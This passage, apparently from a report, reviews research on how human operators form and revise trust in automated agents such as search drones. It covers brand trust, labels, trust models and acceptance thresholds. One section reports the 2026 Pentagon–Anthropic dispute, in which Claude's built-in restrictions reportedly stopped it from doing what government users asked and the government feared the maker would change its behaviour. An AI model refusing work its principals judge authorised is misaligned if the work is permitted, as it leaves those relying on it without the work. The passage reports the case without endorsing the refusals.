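The cases show how the inference fails but not how often people make it. For *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023) surveyed 206 Japanese drivers about nine car brands. The drivers rated their trust in each brand on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "This brand will not let me down". They also imagined that the brand sold a car that could drive itself on any road without supervision, and rated their trust in that system. Nobody could have used such a car, so their ratings of the system measured initial trust.

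Trust in the brand and trust in its imagined system correlated at 0.65, so each accounted for about 43% of the variation in the other. Cui and colleagues published the average ratings for five of the brands but did not name them.

| Brand | Country | Trust in the brand | Trust in its self-driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Japan | 4.75 | 3.91 |
| 2 | Japan | 4.48 | 3.74 |
| 3 | Japan | 3.72 | 3.36 |
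| 5 | Germany | 3.70 | 3.28 |
| 4 | United States | 3.15 | 3.08 |

The brands are in the same order in both columns, but the gap between the top and bottom brands is 1.60 points for the brand rating and only 0.83 points for the system rating. Even the most trusted brand's system scored just below the middle of the scale, so trust in the brand did not make drivers enthusiastic about giving up control of the car.

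Cui and colleagues conclude that trust in a brand affects trust in its system, but their survey can't establish this. Drivers answered the questions about a brand and its system together, and drivers who give high marks to everything would produce a correlation even if brand trust had no effect on system trust. The model's fit statistics also match a sample of about 1,850, which suggests that the analysis treated nine ratings from each of 206 drivers as if they came from different people. If so, it overstates how precisely the survey measured the relationship.

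The differences between brands are harder to dismiss, because every driver rated all nine, so a driver who tended to give high ratings would not have favoured any one brand. Once differences between drivers were set aside, brand accounted for about 10% of the variation in trust in the system. But a brand name brings many things to mind, including the country, the price and the driver's last car. Some drivers may also have known which firms were further ahead with automation, and so judged the technology itself rather than extending their trust in the firm to it.

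Another 103 drivers wrote the words that five of the brands brought to mind. Brand 3 prompted nearly as many words as the two most trusted brands, but almost a quarter of its words concerned recent unethical events. No other brand had negative associations. A scandal would explain why such a familiar Japanese brand scored about a point below Brand 1, and why people also had doubts about a car it had not yet built. But this is only one brand, and nobody measured trust in it before the scandal.

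An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving people the same system under different names. Cui and colleagues report that Forster and colleagues found no effect of brand reputation on trust, although information about reliability did raise it. Perhaps brand matters less once people have better information about the system.

### Confidence in institutions

Much larger surveys have the same weakness. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 46% were willing to trust AI systems. People tended to trust AI more if they had confidence in institutions to develop and use it and thought existing safeguards were adequate.

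A sample that large allows a precise estimate of the relationship, but it doesn't show whether trust in institutions leads to trust in AI or the reverse. People who like AI may be more willing to trust the institutions that use it. The questions also overlap, because confidence that a company will use AI in the public's interest is already an opinion about AI. People in emerging economies reported considerably more trust in AI than those in advanced ones, so some of the relationship could come from differences between countries in how people see technology or answer surveys.

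The survey also asked about AI in general, whereas a coordinator has to judge one drone. Someone can trust universities and still have doubts about a prototype from the local engineering department. Trust in institutions probably predicts whether people welcome a class of machines better than it predicts whether they will rely on a particular one.

### Certification labels

About four in five people in the Melbourne survey said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had assurances such as human oversight or independent checks. But people are often wrong about what would change their minds, and experiments with labels have had more mixed results.

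In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about AI systems with and without a label. The label increased both trust and willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggest that a label can ease worries about privacy and data protection, but does less for worries about how well the system performs, which is what a coordinator most needs to know about a drone.

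*In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an online experiment with 453 people, found that seals generally made no difference to trust in an AI system. Trust did increase among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Trust transfer would predict this, since a seal can pass on only the trust people already have in its issuer. But the researchers could assign only who saw a seal, not who trusted its issuer, and people who trust certifiers may differ in other ways from those who don't.

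The seals in McKnight's website experiment had no detectable effect either. When people don't recognise a label, they also have to judge the organisation behind it, and they may know even less about that organisation than about the maker. These experiments don't show whether labels improve calibration. That depends on whether labelled systems perform better, and the 737 MAX had two fatal crashes despite having every certificate it needed.

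### When one agent fails, do people distrust the others?

An organisation often supplies several agents, so an operator who sees one fail has to decide how much to trust the others. Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*, found that when people used several automated aids, errors by an unreliable aid reduced their trust in a reliable one. Researchers call this a *pull-down effect*.

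In Walliser, de Visser and Shaw's (2016) *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, participants supervised four simulated drones that classified targets as friendly or hostile. When one drone was inaccurate and participants could see information about performance, they rated the other three as less trustworthy, although those three were always right. They also spent more time checking the drones' work.

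*Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues at the US Air Force in which fighter pilots did not react this way. Thirteen current and retired pilots flew six missions in a realistic cockpit simulator. In each, they monitored four collaborative combat aircraft, drones designed to fly alongside a crewed fighter, and chose one to strike a ground target. One of the four drones was unreliable in four of the missions, and all were reliable in the other two. Pilots did not trust the reliable drones significantly less when another drone was unreliable. Giving some drones different names and hinting that they had different capabilities also made no detectable difference.

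A non-significant result from 13 people can't rule out a modest effect. It helps that each pilot rated 12 reliable drones that flew alongside a faulty one and 8 that did not, but ratings from one pilot tend to resemble each other. Lyons calls for replication. The result may differ from earlier studies because fighter pilots are used to judging the members of a formation one by one. The task may also explain the difference, because pilots had to report errors by individual drones and pick one for the strike, which they could hardly do without telling the drones apart. An experiment would need to give novices and pilots the same task to separate these explanations.

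In both drone experiments, distrusting the other drones was a mistake because the researchers had made them reliable. Outside the laboratory, such distrust may be reasonable. Suppose a coordinator thinks there is a 10% chance that a maker's software has a flaw that makes its drones miss half the people they fly over. Without the flaw, they miss 5%. Before any flights, the coordinator should expect a drone from this maker to miss 9.5% of people. If the first drone then misses someone, the chance that the software is flawed rises to 53%, and the coordinator should expect a second drone with the same software to miss 29%, even though the second drone has made no errors. If the second drone came from another maker with separate software, the first drone's miss would be little evidence of how reliable the second is.

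How far trust or distrust in one machine should extend to another depends on what they have in common. All 737 MAX aircraft had MCAS, so regulators were right to ground even those that had never had a problem. Names, logos and paint schemes don't reliably show whether two drones run the same software.

People seem to generalise too widely from one AI system's failure to other AI systems. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) report 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on failures in public services. After an AI system's error, participants expected another AI system to fail more than they expected another official to fail after a human error. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI systems are more alike than people are. The belief is partly true, since many products now run on the same few models, but a benefits calculator and a search drone may have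 almost nothing in common.

### A maker's fate in court: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over trust in Anthropic led to the removal of its widely used AI system, Claude, from American defence work. Claude is a language model that can work as a software agent. Anthropic refused contract terms that would allow the US military to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Department ended its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its own systems and barred other contractors from hiring the company for defence work.

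On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the designations by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a current military operation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to prevent uses that the Department considered authorised and necessary. The Department therefore doubted one of the five premises, that the agent would stay the same.

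The government's supporters argue that a military can't plan around a system whose maker may decide what it will do. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that sides with the government, points in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* to the uncertainty when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system. On this argument the maker's motives matter little, because a refusal in the middle of an operation has the same consequences whether it comes from principle or malice. The majority read the law in a similar way, holding that the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it" (quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

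Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the law to deal with hostile states and other bad actors, not an American company that was open about its restrictions, and that the government was punishing it for its views. Its lawyer told the court that the government could simply not buy Claude if it didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company also saw a contradiction in the Department barring contractors from using Claude because it was a risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

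Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that the majority's broader reading creates uncertainty for other contractors.

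A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had ruled against the parallel designation, which rested on the other law. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record "slim". She found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis to believe that the company would sabotage its model. In its own case, the appeals court found instead that the Department acted because of a contract term it considered essential. It also gave the Department more deference on national security than Lin did.

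The dispute is only partly a case of trust transfer. Claude's refusals gave the Department direct experience of the agent, and the two sides disagreed more about who should control it than about how well it worked. The judges also had to decide whether the designation was lawful, which is a different question from whether Anthropic deserved trust. But because the Department distrusted the company, staff who relied on Claude had to stop using it, whether or not they trusted it themselves.

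On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), describes the designation as still in force.

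## How experience revises the first expectation

Once the drone is flying, the coordinator can compare what people said about it with what it does. The more weight they gave to what they heard, the more slowly the results should change their mind. Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much the results should change it, and several models of trust use this method.

### Counting a report as past searches

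Suppose the coordinator has watched ten searches and later learned that the drone got seven right. A sensible estimate of its success rate is 70%, but a true rate of 60% or 80% wouldn't be surprising. Either rate would be surprising if the drone had got 700 right out of 1,000.

The *Beta distribution* represents both the estimate and the uncertainty around it. It is a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1, and its shape depends on two numbers, α for successes and β for failures. Each success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. The average of the curve, α/(α + β), is the estimate. As the counts grow, the curve narrows, which reflects less uncertainty.

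Before the first flight, the coordinator has no searches to count, but can treat someone else's report as equivalent to a number of observed searches. If an engineer says that the drone succeeds 90% of the time, the coordinator might treat this as equivalent to having watched 20 searches, 18 of them successful. A coordinator who thinks less of the engineer might treat the same report as only four searches, with 3.6 successes and 0.4 failures. Both expect the drone to succeed 90% of the time, but the first is more certain. The standard deviation of the curve is about 7 percentage points for the first coordinator and 13 for the second. The number of imagined searches therefore measures how credible the coordinator finds the engineer, in the same units as experience.

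Now suppose the engineer is wrong, and the drone really succeeds 65% of the time. If the report weighs w searches and the coordinator has seen the results of n real ones, the expected estimate is

(0.9w + 0.65n) / (w + n)

This falls below 75% once n is greater than 1.5w. It therefore takes more than 30 real searches to get below 75% if the report counts as much as 20 searches, and more than 6 if it counts as much as 4.

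| Real searches seen | Expected estimate if the report weighs 20 | Expected estimate if the report weighs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 84% | 75% |
| 10 | 82% | 72% |
| 30 | 75% | 68% |
| 100 | 69% | 66% |

When a source is wrong, the time it takes to correct the first expectation grows in proportion to the source's credibility. For example, a coordinator who believed the engineer five times as much will take five times as long to correct the expectation.

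The same weight is useful when the source is right, so that isn't a reason to discount every source. If the drone does succeed 90% of the time but fails on its first search, the coordinator who gave the report a weight of 20 lowers their estimate only to 86%. The one who gave it a weight of 4 drops to 72% and may send walkers over ground that the drone could have searched.

Correction would probably take longer in practice than the table suggests, because a search counts only if the coordinator learns whether the drone was right. If walkers check one in five of its sectors, the drone must search 150 sectors to produce 30 known results. A coordinator who trusts the drone also has less reason to send anyone to check, so a credible source can both outweigh the evidence and slow its collection. Someone who never uses the drone gets no evidence of their own.

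### Guo and Yang's model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, used the Beta distribution to predict how much people would say they trusted a machine, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their rules are almost the same as simple counting:

- after a success, α grows by wˢ;
- after a failure, β grows by wᶠ;
- predicted trust is α/(α + β).

The difference is that wˢ and wᶠ need not be equal, so a failure can count for more than a success. Both weights also vary from person to person, as do the starting values of α and β, which stand for what the person believed beforehand.

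The data came from an earlier experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. The automatic threat detection was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang learned typical values from the other 38. They gave the model that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its average error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. With a new rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085.

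The comparison slightly favours the new model. The older ones can also use information about what the operator does, such as taking over from the machine, but Guo and Yang removed this so that all three used only the machine's record. Most participants' trust also settled after the early trials, so repeating a person's last rating might have predicted the next few quite well, but Guo and Yang didn't report how accurate that would have been.

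For most participants, failures counted for more than successes. This has an odd consequence in the long run. If a machine's true success rate is r, predicted trust eventually settles at

r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ)

which equals r only if the two weights are equal. Suppose the coordinator counts each failure twice. If the drone's results match its true rate of 65%, the estimate falls below 75% after 9 searches, even when the engineer's report weighs 20. But it passes 65% after 22 searches and keeps falling towards 48%. The habit that corrects overtrust quickly then produces undertrust. (A trust rating of 0.48 doesn't have to mean that someone expects 48% success, so the formula alone doesn't prove that Guo and Yang's participants underestimated their drones.)

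Some people didn't fit the pattern. Guo and Yang called one group "oscillators" because their trust ratings rose and fell throughout, and another "disbelievers" because their trust stayed low however well the drones performed. Four participants almost always reported very low trust. They may have distrusted drones in general, or wanted a success rate higher than 90%.

On average, the starting α was larger than the starting β, so participants began with a favourable view of the drones. A natural reading of the model is that a more credible source adds more imagined trials, but the experiment didn't test this because it didn't vary who described the drones.

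### Adding teammates' reports

Guo and colleagues' Trust Inference and Propagation model adds a rule for what people hear from teammates. They fitted it to the ratings of 15 pairs who took turns with a good drone and a poor one. Direct experience works much as before, except that a session of ten locations adds to both counts at once, according to the shares the drone got right and wrong.

When a partner reports their trust in a drone, the listener compares it with their own. If the partner's is higher, the listener's α grows by

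ŝ × (trust in the partner) × (partner's trust in the drone − own trust in the drone)

If the partner's is lower, β grows by a similar product, with a separate coefficient f̂ in place of ŝ.

For example, suppose a coordinator's counts for a drone are α = 6 and β = 4, so their trust in it is 0.60, and a colleague reports 0.90. Let ŝ be 10. If the coordinator trusts the colleague at 0.8, the report adds 2.4 to α and raises the coordinator's trust in the drone to 0.68. If they trusted the colleague at only 0.2, the same report would raise it to 0.62.

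Under this rule, a report that agrees with what the listener already thinks changes nothing, because the difference between the two is zero. If reports are instead counted as imagined searches, a second person who says "90%" adds more searches and makes the estimate harder to shift. Which method is more sensible depends on where the reports come from. If the engineer, the manager and the neighbouring coordinator are all repeating the result of one trial, the coordinator should count it only once. Their agreement is strong evidence if each of them watched different flights.

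The evidence for the model is limited. Guo and colleagues fitted six parameters for each participant and drone to sixteen ratings, then measured the model's error on those same ratings, so its small errors don't show how well it would predict new ones. The later comparison of friends and strangers doesn't support multiplying a report by trust in the partner. The model also assumes that teammates report honestly, but a manager who chose the drone may not.

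### What people hear against what they see

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested how long a model's stated accuracy affects trust. Participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. In each of 40 cases, they made a prediction, saw a machine-learning model's prediction, and could then change their own. Halfway through, a screen showed them how often they and the model had been right.

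In the first experiment, 1,994 people used a model that was right on 80% of the first 20 cases. Before they started, the researchers told each person that the model's accuracy in earlier tests was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, or gave no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. The stated figure explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer when they disagreed with it before the feedback screen, and 1.4% afterwards. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

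The Beta model predicts this fading and can be used to estimate roughly how much the statement weighed. The share of variation explained grows with the square of an effect, so the effect of the stated accuracy on switching fell by about half. Similar calculations for the other two measures of trust, overall agreement with the model and self-reported trust, give slightly larger falls. If trust rises linearly with estimated accuracy, the Beta model would predict falls of this size for a statement that weighed as much as about 14 to 18 cases. That is close to the heavier of the two weights in the drone example, although the statement was only a sentence in the instructions of an online task.

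The figure is only a rough guide, partly because of how the experiment worked. Participants didn't learn the outcome of each case, so most of their "experience" of the model's accuracy was a second number on a screen. The researchers also repeated the stated accuracy with every prediction, which would have helped participants keep it in mind, whereas a coordinator who heard "90%" once in January gets no reminders.

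The next experiment, with 757 people, fits the Beta model less well. Participants were told that a model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. Half then saw it get 55% of the first 20 cases right, and half saw it get all of them right. Under the Beta model, the 30-point gap between the stated accuracies should shrink by the same amount whatever people observe. But among people who saw the model get every case right, those told 90% still switched more often than those told 60%, while there was no detectable difference among people who saw 55% (p = 0.515).

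One explanation is that people stop believing a source who was badly wrong. The Beta model keeps the weight of the engineer's report fixed, but a coordinator who sees the drone fail five times in ten searches may decide the engineer didn't know what they were talking about and ignore the report. Another explanation is that few people want to follow a model that is right 55% of the time, even if they privately think it's somewhat better than that.

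In the last experiment, with 1,042 people, the researchers compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%. This time, the stated accuracy still affected trust after people had observed an accuracy of 55%. Observed accuracy also affected trust, whichever figure people had heard. A large enough exaggeration may therefore keep affecting trust even after people see poor performance.

Yin and colleagues also looked at how each person's trust changed after the feedback. In the best-fitting pattern, people trusted the model more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. Okamura and Yamada include this comparison with oneself in their definition of overtrust, but a simple estimate of the machine's success rate leaves it out.

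Later work supports the main finding. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, used a similar design and added the model's confidence in each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy both generally influenced trust more than confidence did, especially after people had seen how the model performed. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make a stated accuracy easier to understand but didn't necessarily help people rely on the system appropriately. An operator most needs to know whether the system is right in the case at hand, which a stated accuracy doesn't show. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, point out that 99% accuracy in testing doesn't reveal whether a particular case is the one in a hundred that the system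 gets wrong, or whether it resembles the test cases at all.

### When the wrong figure is too low

A source can exaggerate a machine's abilities, as in the worked example, but it can also understate them. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave people an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. They told one group that it was right 90% of the time, another 75%, and a third 60%. Participants used the aid while doing two tasks at once, over two days in one experiment and four in the other.

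Each group's initial expectations matched what it had heard. After the first day, the group that had heard the aid was 90% reliable gave estimates no different from its real reliability. The group that had heard 60% underestimated the aid's reliability throughout both experiments.

The Beta model can't explain this if it weights successes and failures equally. Both groups started 15 points off, so they should have corrected at the same speed. Unequal weights explain it better. If a failure counts 1.25 times as much as a success, estimates of a 75% reliable aid settle at about 71%. People who heard 90% would come down to near the true figure, while people who heard 60% would never quite reach it. If so, the group that heard the correct figure should also drift slightly below it.

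*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) suggests that failures count for more because people expect automation to be perfect. But participants who had just heard that an aid was right only 60% of the time presumably didn't expect perfection. They may instead have noticed the errors because they were looking for them.

The groups differed little in how much they used the aid. So a wrong figure can leave someone with a poor opinion of a machine for days but hardly change how they use it, at least in a laboratory task where a second job competes for their attention. By contrast, *Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009), which reports research for the tractor maker Deere & Company, showed that even subtle differences in the description of an automated system changed how much people depended on it. The effect lasted through some failures and successes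 but eventually disappeared. People then based their decisions to depend on the system on the errors they had seen when it raised an alarm.

These results differ on how long wrong information affects use. They also differ in task, wording and amount of experience, so it isn't possible to say how many flights it takes for the effect of a bad briefing to wear off. The worked example correctly shows the general pattern of the delay but shouldn't be used to predict its length.

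### Early and late events

In the Beta model, the order of events makes no difference. Ten successes followed by five failures leave the coordinator with the same estimate as five failures followed by ten successes. Order does seem to affect people's trust, but experimental results conflict on whether people give more weight to the first events or the last.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people an automated assistant that helped them judge whether an image contained more orange or more blue. Over 300 trials, the assistant's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Everyone learned the right answer after each trial. Those who began with the accurate assistant trusted it more throughout, and neither group's trust detectably followed the changes in accuracy.

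The Beta model also predicts that the group that started with the better assistant will trust it more, since for most of the session that group had seen a higher success rate. But by the end both groups had seen the assistant succeed on 75% of trials, so the gap in trust should have closed. Holland and Neyedli found no sign that it did, so first impressions appear to last longer than the model predicts.

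This result warrants caution. The statistical test seems to treat repeated ratings from 80 people as more than 450 independent ones, which makes the result look more certain than it is. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found no difference in trust between people whose automation improved and people whose automation got worse (p = 0.82). It is also strange that trust hardly changed when the assistant went from perfect to no better than chance. Some participants may have answered the same question 30 times without much thought.

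In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) reanalysed data from 240 students who classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, the students estimated the chance that the adviser would be right next time. Their estimates moved towards its true reliability but lagged behind it, and depended heavily on how it had just performed.

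The researchers compared several theories of learning. Among students whose answers clearly favoured one theory, a Beta model that counted successes and failures equally best described at most 9% in any condition. The adviser's reliability usually changed partway through, but the figure was still only 4% when reliability stayed at 75%. Guo and Yang's version weights successes and failures unequally and might have done better, but it also ignores their order.

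The theory that did best overall was a two-speed *delta rule*. In a delta rule, a person moves their estimate part of the way towards each new result, counting a success as 100% and a failure as 0%. In the two-speed version, people keep a slow estimate and a fast one. They normally use the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two are far apart, such as after a sudden change. The slow estimate typically moved 1% to 4% of the way towards each result, and the fast one 11% to 44%. If the coordinator expects 90% and the drone fails, a slow rate of 3% lowers the estimate to 87%, while a fast rate of 40% lowers it to 54%.

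In the worked example, the slow estimate gives almost the same answer as the Beta model. If someone starts at 90% with a drone that succeeds 65% of the time, and their estimate moves 3% of the way toward each outcome, they need 31 searches to get below 75%. At 1%, they need 92. A wrong first expectation therefore takes a while to correct under either theory. However, the delta rule has no term for the weight of a report. Under that rule, a credible source would delay correction only if believing it also made people learn more slowly, which the ship experiments didn't test.

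The two sets of results may also be compatible. Strickland and colleagues analysed predictions of the next answer, while Holland and Neyedli asked whether people could trust the system. A coordinator who has just watched the drone miss someone may well expect it to miss the next person too, but still think it is a good drone.

### Who or what gets the blame

All these models assume that a failure is the machine's fault. In a real search, the drone may miss someone because its software is poor, the radio link dropped, or the coordinator typed in the wrong sector. If the coordinator thinks there is a 50% chance that the drone was at fault, it would make sense to add half a failure to β.

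Excusing failures can badly distort the estimate if the excuses are false. Suppose the drone is to blame for every failure, but the coordinator excuses half of them. With a true success rate of 65%, the estimate settles at 79% and never falls below 75%, so the delay in the worked example becomes a permanent error. A credible source makes such excuses more likely, since someone who firmly believes that the drone succeeds 90% of the time will look for another explanation when it fails.

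People can also blame a machine for something it didn't cause. In the mock fire search by Milivojevic and colleagues, the researchers themselves caused the interruption, but *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) quotes a participant who complained that the robot hadn't come to help and added, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Participants can't tell whether a robot can't hear them or won't come. The accuracy experiments above didn't record what people blamed for each error, so they can't show how often either mistake happens.

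### Adjusting trust before the mission

If a wrong first expectation takes dozens of searches to correct, it would be better to correct it before the first search. Webb and Hunt propose doing this as part of what they call active trust management, which covers a mission from preparation to debriefing. They aim for trust that is good enough for the task, which may mean lowering it as well as raising it.

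Before a routine mission, team members would fill in a short questionnaire about the robots they will use. The team would use the answers to plan *trust priming*, which is training that shapes people's understanding of how the robots make decisions and where they may fail. The team would also agree how much the robots may decide for themselves and when a human takes over. For example, a robot that has to choose between continuing its search and helping a civilian should pass the decision to a person. With enough time, the team could repeat these steps. Webb and Hunt accept that a team formed quickly in an emergency could do little of this.

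The proposal is sensible, but there is hardly any evidence for the part that happens before the mission. For priming, Webb and Hunt rely mainly on the chatbot experiment with stated motives, which showed that a description can change trust but not that it can bring trust closer to what the program deserves. In their own mock fire search, changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. This might help a team notice a loss of trust during a mission, but it is not evidence that preparation works.

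Webb and Hunt also expect that agreeing on the robots' autonomy beforehand will increase trust, because people will know what to expect. It might, but someone who learns that a robot will make more decisions than they thought could easily trust it less. Webb and Hunt do not settle whether priming works best hours, days or weeks ahead.

Better sensors wouldn't fill the gap. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) predicted 12 people's trust in a simulated satellite system from their heartbeat, breathing, brain activity, eye movements and clicks. The predictions accounted for about 64% of the variation in ratings on trials the researchers had held back. The researchers had not yet tested the method on new people, and it works only once someone is using the machine.

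A more basic problem with the questionnaire is that a trust score can't be compared directly with the drone's performance. The team would have to ask for an estimate it can check against test results, such as how many of 20 hidden volunteers the drone would find. It should also ask how sure the coordinator is, because the same estimate can take 6 searches to correct or 30, depending on how firmly it is held. It could do this by asking what the coordinator would expect after seeing the drone miss three volunteers in a row. If the estimate barely changes, the coordinator is giving the briefing a lot of weight.

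The team could then fly the drone over those volunteers while the coordinator watches. Everyone would know where the volunteers were, so each pass would be a search with a known outcome, and 30 passes might fit into a weekend. To test whether this preparation works, researchers could give it to half of a group of rescue teams and compare how close the coordinators' estimates in each half are to the drone's real success rate on their first missions. As in the proposed test of different speakers, some teams should get a drone that is worse than its description.

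## The threshold at which an operator accepts an agent

An operator's *acceptance threshold* is the lowest expected success rate at which they will let an agent do a given task. Even with an accurate estimate of the drone's success rate, a coordinator's decision to use it depends on this threshold. Two coordinators could both expect the drone to be right 75% of the time, and one might send it up while the other sends walkers, because the first has a threshold below 75% and the second has one above it.

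Studies of "thresholds" measure several different things, which are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | What it is | How researchers find it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance crossover | The reliability above which people do better with an aid than without it | They compare results with and without the aid |
| Stated minimum | The reliability people say they would accept | They ask |
| Takeover point | The level of trust below which people take back control | They watch when people switch the agent off |

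These thresholds can all differ for the same coordinator. They might tell a researcher that they would accept only a drone that is right at least 95% of the time, yet send up one they expect to be right 80% of the time, and get better results with any drone that is right more than 65% of the time. The takeover point is a level of trust rather than a success rate, so it can't be compared directly with the other two.

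### When a weaker agent is worth using

To work out where the threshold should be, the coordinator can compare two ways of searching a sector.

- *p* is the success rate they expect from the drone, and *q* is the success rate they expect from their own walkers.
- *G* is the gain from a correct result, and *L* is the loss from a wrong one.
- *m* is the cost of monitoring the drone, and *e* is the effort of sending walkers.

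On average, accepting the drone's report is worth pG − (1 − p)L − m, and sending walkers is worth qG − (1 − q)L − e. The drone is the better choice when the first amount is larger, which happens when

p > q + (m − e)/(G + L)

Suppose walkers are right 80% of the time, and let G = 10, L = 30, m = 1 and e = 5. The threshold is then 0.80 − 4/40 = 0.70. The drone can be up to ten percentage points less accurate than the walkers because it saves four units of effort per sector, which equals the value of ten points of accuracy.

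If a wrong result costs 150 instead of 30, the same saving makes up for only 2.5 points, and the threshold rises to 0.775. As the stakes grow, the threshold approaches the walkers' 80% but stays below it as long as monitoring the drone costs less than sending walkers.

Heavy monitoring removes this advantage. If the coordinator watches the whole video feed and m rises to 5, the drone has to be as good as the walkers. If m rises to 9, the drone has to be right 90% of the time. A coordinator who distrusts the drone will probably watch it more closely, which makes the drone less worth using even if it performs well.

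Monitoring can be worthwhile if it catches errors. Suppose the coordinator spots half of the drone's mistakes in time to correct them. At m = 5, the threshold falls to 0.60, because a drone that is right 60% of the time ends up with 80% correct results. At m = 9, the threshold is 0.80. Close monitoring is therefore wasteful mainly when the coordinator can't tell from the video whether the drone is wrong.

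The rule also assumes that a failure is equally bad whoever causes it. A coordinator may expect harsher criticism for a person the drone missed than for one the walkers missed. If a failure by the drone counts as a loss of 60 and one by the walkers as a loss of 30, the threshold rises from 0.70 to about 0.83. This coordinator would reject a drone that is slightly better than the walkers, which is reasonable from their own point of view but bad for the missing people.

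The coordinator also needs separate thresholds for accepting sightings and "clear" reports. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) gives an example of an aid that is right 57% of the time when it sounds an alarm and 82% of the time when it stays silent. A false "clear" may leave someone on the hill, which is worse than a wasted walk to a false sighting, so it may make sense to follow up sightings even if most are wrong.

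*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) shows that a less accurate AI can lead to better human decisions if its confidence scores separate its correct answers from its mistakes more reliably. Suppose one drone is right in 80% of sectors and marks none as doubtful. Another is right in 75% but marks 40 of every 100 sectors as doubtful. It is right in 45% of the doubtful sectors and 95% of the others. If the coordinator sends walkers to the doubtful sectors, 89% of the results will be right. With the original costs, the second drone is the better choice even when the 40 walks are included.

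People seem to trade accuracy for effort as the rule describes. Schuler gave participants an automated aid for spotting threats while they also did a tracking task. The participants accepted some loss of accuracy on the threats so that they could pay more attention to the tracking. Some of the choices that Okamura and Yamada counted as overtrust could be reasonable for the same reason. But in bad weather those choices reduced accuracy by more than 25 percentage points, so the effort saved would have to be worth more than a quarter of G + L, which is a high value for the effort of looking at a picture.

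### Where the 70% figure comes from

The best-known estimate of the performance crossover is 70% reliability. Wickens and Dixon got it in 2007 by pooling 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect diagnostic aid and people working without one. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues describe the scoring in *Separation Management* (2012). Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison as 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few more extreme results scored 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% interval from 63% to 77%.

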